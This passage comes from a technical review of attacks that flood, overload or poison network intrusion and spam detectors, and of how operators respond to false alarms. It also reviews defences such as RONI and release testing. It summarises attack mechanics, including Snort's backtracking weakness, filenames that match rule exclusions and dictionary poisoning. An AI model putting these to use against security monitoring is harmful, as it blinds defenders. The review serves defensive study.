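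A detector can dismiss some of these floods by checking whether a suspicious packet belongs to a real connection. Patton and colleagues proposed this because a tool that sends isolated packets skips the exchange that opens a connection. An attacker who completes the exchange has to receive replies, which makes it harder to use random false addresses and easier for operators to block the source.

Mutz and colleagues considered signature-matching detectors more vulnerable to flooding than anomaly detectors, since an attacker can build traffic to fit a known signature. They did not test an anomaly detector, which may be no safer, because it flags whatever looks unusual and unusual traffic is not hard to produce. In *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) include false positives among the possible attacks on a learned detector already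 running. They add that a false alarm may trigger a harmful automatic response, such as deleting important data.

MITRE's current catalogue entry for flooding a learned system is *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. It describes adversaries who send data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the system's mistakes. The entry also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can make an agent produce a stream of minor events or approval requests that a person has to review.

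### A model of overloaded attention

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models how a flood of alarms affects the person reading them. In an informational denial-of-service attack, an attacker uses up people's attention with decoys so that they miss the real attacks.

In the model, decoys and real attacks arrive at random intervals, and each sets off an alert. The operator has to inspect the alert to tell whether a decoy or a real attack caused it. A correct judgement takes time, and the operator abandons an unfinished inspection whenever a new alert draws their attention. Software can prevent some of these interruptions by highlighting only every *m*-th alert and making the rest inconspicuous. The operator then has *m* intervals for each inspection, but never looks at the other alerts.

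In the simplest version, an inspection needs a fixed time. Let *x* be that time divided by the average interval between alerts. The chance that the operator finishes an inspection is:

*P*(*m*) = e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*m*−1)/(*m* − 1)!)

Suppose an inspection takes two minutes and an alert arrives every minute on average, so that *x* is 2:

| Alerts highlighted | Inspections finished | Share of all alerts fully inspected |
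|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 14% | 14% |
| One in 2 | 41% | 20% |
| One in 3 | 68% | 23% |
| One in 4 | 86% | 21% |
| One in 6 | 98% | 16% |

Highlighting fewer alerts always improves the remaining inspections. But when fewer than one in three alerts are highlighted, the operator loses more by skipping alerts than they gain by finishing inspections.

Huang and Zhu assigned a reward to each correct decision and a penalty to each alert left undecided. In one numerical example, the risk fell as the software highlighted fewer alerts, down to about one in four, and rose when it highlighted fewer still. They call this the law of rational risk-reduction inattention. It held only when the penalty was about as large as the reward. When the penalty was much larger, the lowest risk came from highlighting every alert, even though inspections were then hurried.

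That condition depends on how they add up the costs. Their risk measure counts costs per inspection, and an inspection that spans four alerts is charged for four alerts, while one that spans a single alert is charged for one. Let *c* be the cost of an undecided alert and *R* the reward for a correct decision, and assume that every finished inspection gives the right answer. The average cost per alert is then:

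*c* − (*R* + *c*) × *P*(*m*)/*m*

The best *m* is now the one with the highest *P*(*m*)/*m* (the last column of the table), whatever the values of *c* and *R*. Ignoring some alerts is worthwhile whenever *x* is greater than 1, meaning that alerts arrive faster than the operator can inspect them. If the model describes the operator correctly, the case for deliberate inattention is therefore stronger than Huang and Zhu's condition suggests.

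The weak point is Huang and Zhu's assumption that alerts cannot wait, which may be true in the control room of a power station. In the example, an operator who finished each alert before opening the next would fully inspect half of all alerts, more than twice as many as the best highlighting achieves. An analyst who works through a list has less need for software that prevents interruptions, though a flood still makes the list longer.

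*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models a more realistic operator, who can choose whether to switch to a new alert and works less efficiently once too many alerts arrive during an inspection. The software learns from the results how many alerts to play down after each one the operator opens. In simulated 24-hour shifts at an industrial plant, the best policy was to play down the next three alerts, the most the simulation allowed. This reduced the expected cost by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert.

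All results in both papers are simulated. Huang and Zhu took the arrival and inspection times from earlier literature and based the costs on analysts' salaries and estimated losses, including $300 for each alert left unfinished. They did not observe any operators, so the 20% benefit is a simulation result that has not been measured in practice.

In the simulation, each event also used some of the attacker's resources. When a decoy took a tenth of the resources of a real attack, the attacker did the most damage by sending almost only decoys. Once decoys made up more than 80% of the attacks, playing down alerts no longer reduced the risk. When a decoy took half the resources of a real attack, the most damaging mixture was about half decoys and half real attacks. A tool like Stick needs very few resources to produce decoys, so the software would help least against the kind of flood that people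 feared in 2001.

In these models, the operator inspects alerts throughout the shift and never stops using the detector. The models give a reason an attacker might flood a detector that stays on, but cannot predict when a flood would make people remove it.

### When the detector cannot keep up

An attacker can exhaust the operators with a flood of alarms, but can also exhaust the detector's computing capacity. The effect of an overload depends on where the detector sits. A detector that watches a copy of the traffic misses whatever it has no time to inspect, but the traffic still reaches its destination. A detector in the traffic's path delays or drops the packets it cannot process in time, unless its designers let traffic bypass inspection during an overload, which keeps the network running but leaves it unprotected.

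If traffic passes uninspected, the attacker gets the main benefit of a disabled detector without persuading anyone to switch it off. If traffic stops, legitimate users lose their connections, which gives the operators an immediate reason to take the detector out of the path.

A small amount of traffic can be enough to overload a detector. Some programs handle ordinary input quickly but take far longer on the worst possible input, which an attacker can send on purpose. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, found such a weakness in the way Snort compared packets with its rules. Certain packets made Snort repeat comparisons that had already failed, so inspection took up to 1.5 million times as long as for ordinary traffic. About 8% of more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree.

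On a live test system, 4 kilobits per second of attack traffic was enough to keep Snort disabled, and hundreds of intrusions could pass undetected during an attack. Smith and colleagues then changed Snort to remember which comparisons had failed. With this change, attack packets took at most about ten times as long to process as ordinary ones, and Snort detected every intrusion in the test. The developers adopted the change. CIRCL's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007), a public vulnerability record, lists only versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

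Bro, another network detector, had the same kind of weakness as Snort. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem to make Bro drop as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes. In both cases a better algorithm removed the weakness without making the detector less sensitive. Operators who diagnose such an overload can therefore install an update and keep the detector. Diagnosis may take some time, because an overloaded detector may raise few alarms and the attack can look like a faulty or undersized machine.

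### What remains after the attacker stops

| | Flooding | Overload | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Sending events that the detector inspects, with some idea of what sets off alarms | Sending such events, with knowledge of what is slow to process | Getting data into the training set before the detector retrains |
| Duration | While the attacker sends, plus any backlog or muted rules | While the attacker sends, plus the time to recover | Until operators remove the data or restore an earlier version, or new data outweighs it |
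| Who is hit by the errors | Analysts, and owners of imitated addresses if the detector blocks | The whole protected network, or everyone whose traffic has to pass through the detector | Legitimate users whose activity resembles the poisoned data |
| How it shows | A burst of alarms about incoming events | High processor load and lost packets, perhaps with few alarms | More alarms about ordinary activity, with no unusual traffic at the time |
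| Are fixed rules equally exposed? | Yes, perhaps more so if the rules are public | Yes, as Snort and Bro were | No, unless a program generates the rules from traffic |

The access an attacker needs for poisoning varies more than the table can show. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* lists a compromised supplier or access the attacker has already gained to the system. The attacker in the spam filter experiment needed neither, because the victim's filter trained on whatever mail arrived.

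That experiment is also direct evidence of the main difference between poisoning and flooding. Nelson and colleagues tested the poisoned filter on messages from the original collection, so every legitimate message it misclassified came from someone other than the attacker. In a flood, the attacker's own events cause the extra alarms. The number of new alarms returns to normal when the attacker stops sending, whereas a poisoned detector keeps raising alarms about its own users.

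A flood can still have lasting effects. In the earlier example, the five analysts can clear 180 alarms a day and normally receive 109, which leaves room for 71 more. If they read the 450 alarms from a two-second burst one by one, they would need more than six days to catch up. A rule muted during the flood stays muted until somebody restores it. If a blocking detector has cut off an innocent machine because of forged packets, the machine stays cut off until the block ends.

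Poisoning can wear off, at a rate that depends on how much clean data arrives and how often the detector retrains. Suppose a sphere-based detector stores 10,000 points, replaces a random one whenever a new one arrives, and learns continuously from a million legitimate events a day. Once the attack stops, each legitimate event removes on average 1/10,000 of the remaining shift, so half the shift disappears in about ten minutes. Recovery would be slower if the detector did not learn from the legitimate events it now rejects. A detector that retrains weekly could keep its errors for a week before it began to recover.

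A personal spam filter recovers far more slowly. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised the score of a project's name from 0 to 0.66. Suppose the attack then stops, and the user receives 100 legitimate and 100 spam messages a week and labels them all correctly. The score takes about 3,300 more messages, or a little over 16 weeks, to fall to 0.60, where the filter starts to ignore the word. During that time, the affected mail comes from the user's own colleagues, and blocking the attacker's address does not help.

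## How operators react when alarms stop being reliable

Nelson and colleagues predicted that people will stop using a spam filter that misfiles enough of their legitimate mail, but none of the poisoning experiments tested this. Evidence about how operators react comes from a laboratory experiment, studies of working security teams and a few incidents. Nearly all of it concerns accidental false alarms, mostly from detectors with hand-written rules.

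### An experiment with unreliable alarms

In autumn 2019, 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington acted as junior security analysts. They came from computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses. All the alarms they judged were for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them. Some alarms pointed to an intruder, while others were false, for instance because the user had connected through a virtual private network, which can make a computer appear to be somewhere else.

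Each participant saw 50 alarms and could escalate an alarm to a senior analyst, dismiss it or answer "I don't know". In one group 25 of the 50 alarms were false, and in the other 43 were, a false alarm share of 86%. Nobody told the participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* gives results for 51 people, leaving out one who failed an attention check:

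| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Share of real intrusions escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Share of real intrusions escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision (share of escalated alarms that were real), median | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

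The abstract describes the second group's precision as "47% lower". The difference is 47 percentage points, and in relative terms precision was 59% lower.

That difference comes almost entirely from the mix of alarms, because people who face more false alarms escalate more of them even if they judge each one as well as before. The averages in the table imply that the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw, and the second group about 23%. If people in the second group had judged as the first group did, each would have escalated about 5.5 of the seven real alarms and 12 of the 43 false ones, for a precision of 31%. Their actual precision was slightly higher.

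The extra time reflects a real change in behaviour, since participants in the second group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the first. The second group may have put more effort into checking, or seen too few real alarms to learn what one looks like. If the effect carried over to the five analysts in the earlier example, false alarms would take up their time and also reduce the number of alarms they could clear from 180 a day to about 130.

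The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real intrusions they escalated. A moderate loss is still possible, because the second group's mean was nine points lower and each person in it saw only seven real alarms. An earlier study of malicious e-mail by Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at recognising attacks only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

Participants showed no sign of giving up during sessions of about an hour, though they could not mute or disable anything. The group with more false alarms reported no more frustration than the other group and was just as confident in its answers. One member of that group escalated doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Someone who had dealt with that many false alarms every day for a year might feel differently.

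Older laboratory studies address disuse more directly. When researchers told people that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people acted on about that share of its alarms. If they had too little information to check an alarm, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. The Wilmington volunteers had a guide that explained how to check each alarm, but operators of a poisoned detector that gives only a score could have no way to check its alarms.

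### What analysts say about alarms they distrust

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to alarms. A lead analyst said that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

Most of these alarms turned out to be what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that knowingly runs them. An analyst still has to spend time on such an alarm but does not blame the tool for it. This may explain an apparent contradiction with *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), whose 18 interviewees did not consider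 false positives a major problem. They complained most about how little of their own networks they could see.

Alarms caused by poisoning would be different, because the detector would be wrong about ordinary activity and nothing in the organisation's circumstances would explain the alarm. Analysts who put up with a 99% share of benign triggers might lose patience much sooner with these errors. The interviews don't show whether this is so, because no interviewee described a poisoned detector.

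The interviewees spoke more about ignoring alarms than about removing tools. One said that if a badly written signature fires constantly, "nobody's got the time to review all of them". Another had little respect for commercial products that do not show why they raised an alarm. A third said that analysts take no action when an alarm's description is too vague to show whether an attack has happened.

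Other pressures keep detectors in service. A company that monitors networks for clients may look incompetent or face a fine if it misses an intrusion, so its analysts tend to report too much. One such company had a customer that sold a product with "drop table" in its name, a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The manager who described this thought the signature (the pattern that triggers the alarm) was poor but said "you can't turn that signature off", presumably because it also catches real attacks.

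Only two of the 20 people who answered a separate survey by Alahmadi and colleagues used tools based on machine learning, so the interviews are weak evidence about learned detectors. One interviewee expected many false alarms from such tools because people do not behave the same way every day. A team that already doubts a tool may be more willing to stop using it.

### Recognising a false alarm without knowing its cause

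An operator who knows why a detector is failing can try to repair it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how often analysts know the cause of an alarm. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European operations centre six cases from the centre's own records, of which four were false alarms and two were real. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, and they had to justify each decision in writing.

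The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%. Someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had set off alarms about legitimate traffic. Eleven analysts recognised the alarms as false, but only one could explain why, and some said the activity simply felt normal. Several analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or in the centre's database of machines.

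Poisoning would be harder to diagnose than any of these cases, because the cause lies in old training data rather than in the event on the analyst's screen. Analysts like these would probably notice that a poisoned detector was raising false alarms, but many would struggle to tell poisoning from bad tuning. Moosmann and colleagues asked only for a verdict and a reason, so their results do not show whether anyone would have muted the rule. The centre had no AI-based tools at the time.

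### A centre that kept its detector running

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the last 20 months, only about 0.01% were linked to a true attack (the figure mentioned earlier), while 27% were failed attacks and 49% were benign triggers. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

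The security team had nine members. Until August 2020 the detector raised about 135,000 alerts a day, partly because a network of hijacked devices was scanning the centre. Later, after the team had improved its rules, the detector raised about 25,000 a day. A new system handled 45% of these automatically by blocking their source, which left about 13,800 a day for people. At the earlier pace of 36 alerts a day per analyst, reading them all would have taken about 380 analysts.

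The team kept this detector long after staff could no longer read its alarms, the point at which a detector supposedly becomes useless. It added more filtering between the detector and the staff. It also introduced automatic blocking, although teams that distrust their alarms are usually wary of it. The system blocked only addresses that matched high-confidence patterns, but about 39% of the alerts it acted on were still benign triggers, including some scans by security companies. Blocking a harmless scanner probably does the centre little harm. If poisoning made a detector block the centre's own researchers, the team would have a much stronger reason to turn blocking off.

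The operators kept the detector but did not examine most of its alerts. The most persistent "attacker" in the blocking records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the system and never documented. The detector also merged many scanning alerts into summaries that left out the addresses of the scanned machines, so Yang, Chen and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of the alerts from the later period.

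In November 2021 an intruder entered through a database account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, at 3:44 a.m., when the compromised machine began scanning other computers. An analyst cut the machine off at 7:11, by which time the attack had set off about 1,100 alerts. The early hour may explain the delay better than distrust of the alerts does. Either way, the intruder was as free to act for three and a half hours as if the detector had been switched off, even though it was still running.

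### How operators mute rules, and for how long

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 professionals who write or adjust rules for network detectors. Their organisations judged a rule mainly after deployment, by how many alerts and false positives it produced. Those that bought rules had to disable or adjust the noisy ones themselves, or tolerate the noise. They had hardly any way to learn from intrusions that a rule had missed.

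An attacker who causes false alarms therefore worsens the figure that these organisations watch. If they mute a rule in response, none of the figures they collect will show the resulting loss of detection. *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (Moran, 2026) also reports that analysts often ignore alerts, disable rules or pass alerts to colleagues, but it takes this from a survey of the literature and gives no measurements.

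*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) provides the best measurements of muting, based on nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,000 hand-written detection rules that many organisations use. When a rule is too noisy, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alarm. One rule raised an alarm whenever someone deleted or disabled certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of its built-in antivirus program. Upgrades to that program also removed and restored its tasks, so in December 2022 a maintainer excluded all changes made by a machine's own account. An intruder who gains control of that account can now delete the tasks without setting off the rule.

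Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U explain why maintainers prefer adding an exclusion to the alternatives. Deleting the rule loses everything it detects, lowering its severity leaves the number of alarms unchanged, and rewriting it takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Operators of a learned detector can also add exclusions by filtering its alarms afterwards, but they would need a great many exclusions if poisoning has spread the errors over many kinds of ordinary activity.

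Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Most withdrawals came within the first year, and almost none came after two years. The researchers suggest that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the alarm that would have prompted them to reconsider the exclusion.

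Maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when it weakened the collection's only rule for an attack technique. The study found 71 such exclusions, and 63 were still in force at the end.

These figures support Patton and colleagues' warning that an attacker can trick an administrator into filtering out an alarm. An attacker who provokes an exclusion can expect it to last for years. It may also be easy to exploit, because an attacker without special privileges could match 64% of the exclusions that named a file or folder by giving a program a suitable file name.

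The study is limited as evidence about a working operations centre because SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations and do not have to read the alarms themselves. The researchers also used a program to identify exclusions, and when one of them checked a sample by hand, about 83% of the changes the program had flagged were in fact exclusions. They did not count abandoned rules, so the figures show how durable muting is but not how often maintainers give up on a rule altogether.

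### Altered files and the accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of tricking rivals into flagging harmless files. The alleged scheme closely resembles the attack in the 2006 question. By their account, staff took files found on many computers, inserted code that made them look infected, and submitted the altered copies anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals that collected samples there would then also flag the originals. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

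Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. It said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party led it to misclassify files from the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

Microsoft's account is better evidence that somebody was circulating altered files, because it does not depend on the former employees. Dennis Batchelder, who led the company's malware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program was quarantining printer code. His team took about six hours to discover that someone had added malicious code to a copy of the legitimate file, and that Microsoft had earlier classified the altered copy as malware. Over the following months the team found thousands more altered files. Batchelder did not try to identify who had made them.

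Antivirus companies had reason to know that such errors could spread. In 2010 Kaspersky described an experiment in which it had declared ten harmless files malicious on VirusTotal. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2015 that it had also run similar tests on its rivals. Both companies said they ran the tests to show that others copied verdicts without checking them. The tests show that the method could work, but they are not evidence that either company used it to do harm.

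Public accounts support the claim that someone deliberately caused false positives in commercial antivirus products. Who did it is disputed. The accusation against Kaspersky rests on two unnamed people, and the company denies it. If the accusation is true, the aim was to damage rivals' standing with their customers, which is close to trying to get a detector removed. The reports describe customers who complained and a company that repaired its product, but they don't describe anyone who stopped using an antivirus program because of the altered files.

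It is also unclear how far this counts as poisoning a learned detector, because the altered files entered a process in which programs and people classified samples, and the reports do not show that a model retrained on them. Yang, Wang and colleagues later demonstrated such retraining in an experiment with the same kind of altered file.

### Protections turned down without an attack

Accidental false positives have led to less drastic measures than switching a detector off completely. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft's security software broke one of its attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour that malware often uses. The rule was meant to stop macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions, but after the update it deleted shortcuts to ordinary programs from the Start menu and taskbar. Microsoft advised administrators to put the rule in audit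 mode, in which it records events without blocking them, until a corrected update reached them.

In this case Microsoft, the supplier, recommended turning off a protection because of false positives. The advice applied briefly to one rule and left its logging on. Microsoft did not publish how many administrators followed the advice, or how many later forgot to turn blocking back on. The rule was not a learned detector, and nobody had attacked it.

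The case of Target, a US retailer, is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2013 intruders installed malware on its network to steal customers' payment card data. Target's new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Alahmadi and colleagues repeat an earlier report that Target's security staff had turned this function off.

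They add that this setting is common, because false positives have made most operations centres unwilling to let a tool take actions that could disrupt the business. This is plausible, but they give no evidence that false positives were the reason at Target. The tool was only months old, and the staff may have wanted to test it before letting it delete files. The case still shows how much an intruder can gain, even against a working detector, when its automatic response is off and its operators do not act on the alarm.

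### No confirmed case of the whole chain

There is no publicly confirmed case in which someone poisoned a learned detector and its operators switched it off because of the resulting errors. The altered antivirus files come closest to the poisoning, and Microsoft's 2023 advice is an example of switching off a detector because of its errors, though no attacker was involved.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that the attack does not happen. Operations centres rarely publish their internal records, and few of the centres in these studies used learned detectors. An operator who muted a poisoned detector might blame bad tuning and never look for an attacker.

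To confirm a case, an investigator would need the poisoned training data, the detector's error rates before and after the poisoning, and a dated record of who turned the detector down and why. Even well-run centres may not keep all of this. The supercomputing centre wrote forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, but Yang, Chen and colleagues could tell from the reports when the attack began in only 54% of cases.

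## Defences, and what to do instead of switching off

Operators usually discover poisoning, if at all, after the false alarms have begun. Their options then depend on what they prepared earlier, above all a record of where each training item came from and an older version of the detector that still works.

### Limiting what one source can teach

A simple defence is to limit how much of the training set any one source can supply. With a cap of 0.1% per source, an attacker who needs 1% of the data has to control at least ten sources. How hard that is depends on what counts as a source. An attacker can easily invent sender addresses, but accounts at authenticated domains are harder to get. Kloft and Laskov's formula and the Kearns and Li limit support using a cap because both tie the possible damage to the attacker's share of the training data.

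A cap on the number of messages alone would have let through the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which supplied 1% of the messages but more than three-quarters of the words. A limit on message length would have helped. Nelson reports that fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the test collection had more than 5,000 words. With a 5,000-word limit, an attacker would have to split the Aspell dictionary over 20 messages, and so would need about 20 times as many messages for a similar effect. A limit of 25,000 words would still admit the shorter Usenet list. Nelson warns that the collection had lost many of its attachments, so a strict limit might exclude more real mail than these figures suggest.

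For a malware detector, the equivalent rule is to count near-identical files as one item. This would reduce the five altered copies in Yang, Wang and colleagues' smallest attack to one. They did not test an attack with only one copy, so it is unclear whether the rule would stop defamation or only weaken it.

### Testing each item before training on it

A defender can also measure what each new item does to the detector. Nelson and colleagues proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which works as follows for a spam filter:

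1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters and compare the errors.
4. Repeat this for five independent draws and average the difference.
5. If the new message does too much harm on average, leave it out of training.

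The test is sensitive because the training set is tiny. One new message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, whereas one among 10,000 would hardly change the filter.

In 2008 the researchers tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 would have caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam.

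Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. They could see the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 only after the test, and finding no wrong rejections in a sample of 120 is compatible with a true rate of wrong rejections of up to 2.5%. They also didn't test ordinary legitimate messages as candidates, so the result doesn't show how much good mail RONI would keep out of training.

Nelson answered some of these doubts in 2010 with a larger test. It used training and validation sets of 100 messages each, and set the threshold three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 trusted messages. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. With RONI, the filter passed 95% of legitimate mail under each dictionary attack, compared with 47% under the Usenet attack without it. But RONI also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When there was no attack,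 RONI reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter passed from 97% to 95%, and raised the share it marked as spam from 0.0% to 0.3%.

A user of a spam filter would probably accept a false positive rate of 0.3%, but a network operator might not, because on the illustrative network it means 3,000 false alarms a day. The spam figure does not carry over directly to intrusion detection, but it is a reason to measure how a defence affects false alarms in quiet times before adopting it.

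RONI missed most of the messages in the focused attack because it can only detect harm to mail that resembles its validation set. A dictionary attack damages almost all mail, so any sample will reveal it, but the focused attack damages one future message that is not in the sample. In Nelson's test, RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even in the second case, only 21% of the targets reached the inbox.

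This failure could lead operators to switch the detector off mainly when the target is a very popular program. In that case, the defender knows the likely targets in advance and can put genuine copies of the most common programs in the validation set. Nobody appears to have tested RONI with such a validation set.

Nelson acknowledges that RONI needs a lot of computation and may slow learning, because a new type of spam can look harmful to a filter that has never seen it. With three training sets per candidate, testing a million events a day would take at least three million training runs. At one second per run, that would keep 35 machines busy around the clock. A word-counting filter can add a message in much less than a second, but a large neural network may need far longer.

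Testing items in batches, such as all the data from one source, would cut the work. It might also catch an attacker who spreads a dictionary over many short messages that each do too little harm to fail the test alone. This is an inference from how the test works. A batch test could also reject a good source because of a few bad items.

### Moving the threshold or changing the learner

A defender can move the thresholds to fit the changed scores instead of cleaning the data. Nelson and colleagues tested this "dynamic threshold" defence on SpamBayes. They trained the filter on half of the training mail and scored the other half. For any threshold, they counted the spam that scored below it and the legitimate mail that scored above it as errors. They set the lower threshold where missed spam made up 5% or 10% of these errors, and the upper one where it made up 95% or 90%. The filter marked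 messages between the two as "unsure".

The defence partly worked against the dictionary attacks. The filter never put legitimate mail in the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. The user would no longer lose legitimate mail but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, which is close to having no filter.

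A third approach is to choose a learning method that is less sensitive to extreme data. Nelson's thesis tests this on Abilene, a US research network, with a detector that learns the main patterns in traffic volume and flags whatever they do not account for. An attacker adds traffic in advance so that the learned patterns will also account for a later attack. With 10% added traffic, the original detector's trade-off between detection and false alarms became much worse. A version called Antidote, which uses a more robust method, performed about as well as the original on clean data, and its performance changed only slightly under attack.

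The attacker in that experiment was trying to evade detection, so the experiment is indirect evidence about false alarms. The usual formula for setting the alarm threshold suited the original detector, but with the robust method it would have flagged an unacceptable amount of normal traffic, so Antidote needed a different formula. An operator who changes the learning method but keeps the old formula could therefore cause the false alarms that the change was meant to prevent.

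### How large a release test has to be

Even if poisoned data enters the training set, operators can compare each retrained detector with its predecessor before deploying it. For this they need a set of legitimate and malicious events that no outsider can add to and that the detector never trains on. Collecting enough legitimate events is the hard part.

Suppose the old detector's false positive rate is known to be 0.01%, and the operators want to notice a rise to 0.02%. On the illustrative network this would take false alarms from 100 to 200 a day, just past what five analysts can read. The table assumes independent events and a rule that rejects a sound detector less than 5% of the time:

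| Legitimate test events | False positives expected at 0.01% | Expected at 0.02% | Reject the new version at | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 or more | 14% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 or more | 54% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 or more | 84% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 or more | 97% |

A test set of 10,000 legitimate events would therefore miss a doubling of false alarms six times out of seven. Running the old and new versions on the same events helps, because operators can look at the alarms that only the new version raises. If the new version repeats all the old false positives and adds as many again, 100,000 events are enough to catch the change about 97% of the time.

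Operators need far fewer malicious events to notice a drop in the detection rate. With 100, they have an 87% chance of noticing that it has fallen from 90% to 80%.

Events from a real network are not independent, since one backup job can produce thousands of near-identical records. The useful size of a test set is therefore closer to the number of different activities it contains than to the number of records. Operators should weight each program by how often people run it, so that flagging a popular office application counts as thousands of errors instead of one.

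Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss gradual changes. If every weekly release raises false positives by 10%, too little for the test to detect, the rate more than doubles in eight weeks. Nelson simulated gradual poisoning against the Abilene detector, increasing the added traffic by 1% to 15% a week. The faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took longer but were harder to notice. Also testing each release against a fixed older version would expose the accumulated change.

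A protected test set does not reveal a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in it. Spelter and colleagues therefore train a reference detector on a small trusted sample and compare how the two detectors respond to altered events. They change one feature of an attack, such as its duration, until the detector classifies it as normal. If changing a feature works much better against the suspect detector than against the reference, that feature is probably part of a trigger. In the examples they report, the poisoned feature ranked first or second. They looked only for changes that hide attacks, but they note that the method can search for other outcomes, so an operator might use it to look for small changes that turn normal events into alarms.

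Operators can run a new version silently beside the old one on live traffic before letting it block anything. The illustrative network produces 100,000 events in under two and a half hours, but a week-long trial would also cover weekly jobs. Analysts need to check only a sample of the events the two versions disagree on. An attacker who knows about the trial can send odd events to make the new version look bad, so a failed trial is a reason to investigate before discarding the update.

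Operators should keep several old versions of the detector, each with a list of the data it was trained on, because last week's version is no use as a replacement if the poisoning began two months ago.

### Ranking alerts so that people read the right ones

Some false alarms will get past these defences, but operators can limit the harm by changing the order in which people read alarms. Many organisations already use risk-based alerting, which scores each alarm based on other alarms about the same machine or user. A crashed document reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one machine within a day they suggest an intrusion.

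In September, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) published the first systematic test of the method, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored alerts on five properties: the severity of the rule, the number of alerts close together, the number of different alert types close together, rarity, and irregular timing. They combined these into a weighted score, setting the weights for each of eight datasets using only the other seven. They measured each ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The combined score averaged 0.92 across the datasets, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

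In one dataset with 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the true ones. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. In another dataset, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the top 10% contained 50 of the true ones, and ranking by severity would have put about eight there.

The number of different alert types was the most useful single property, while rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes a general weakness of rankings based on event frequency: attackers who use legitimate system commands produce the same statistics as ordinary work.

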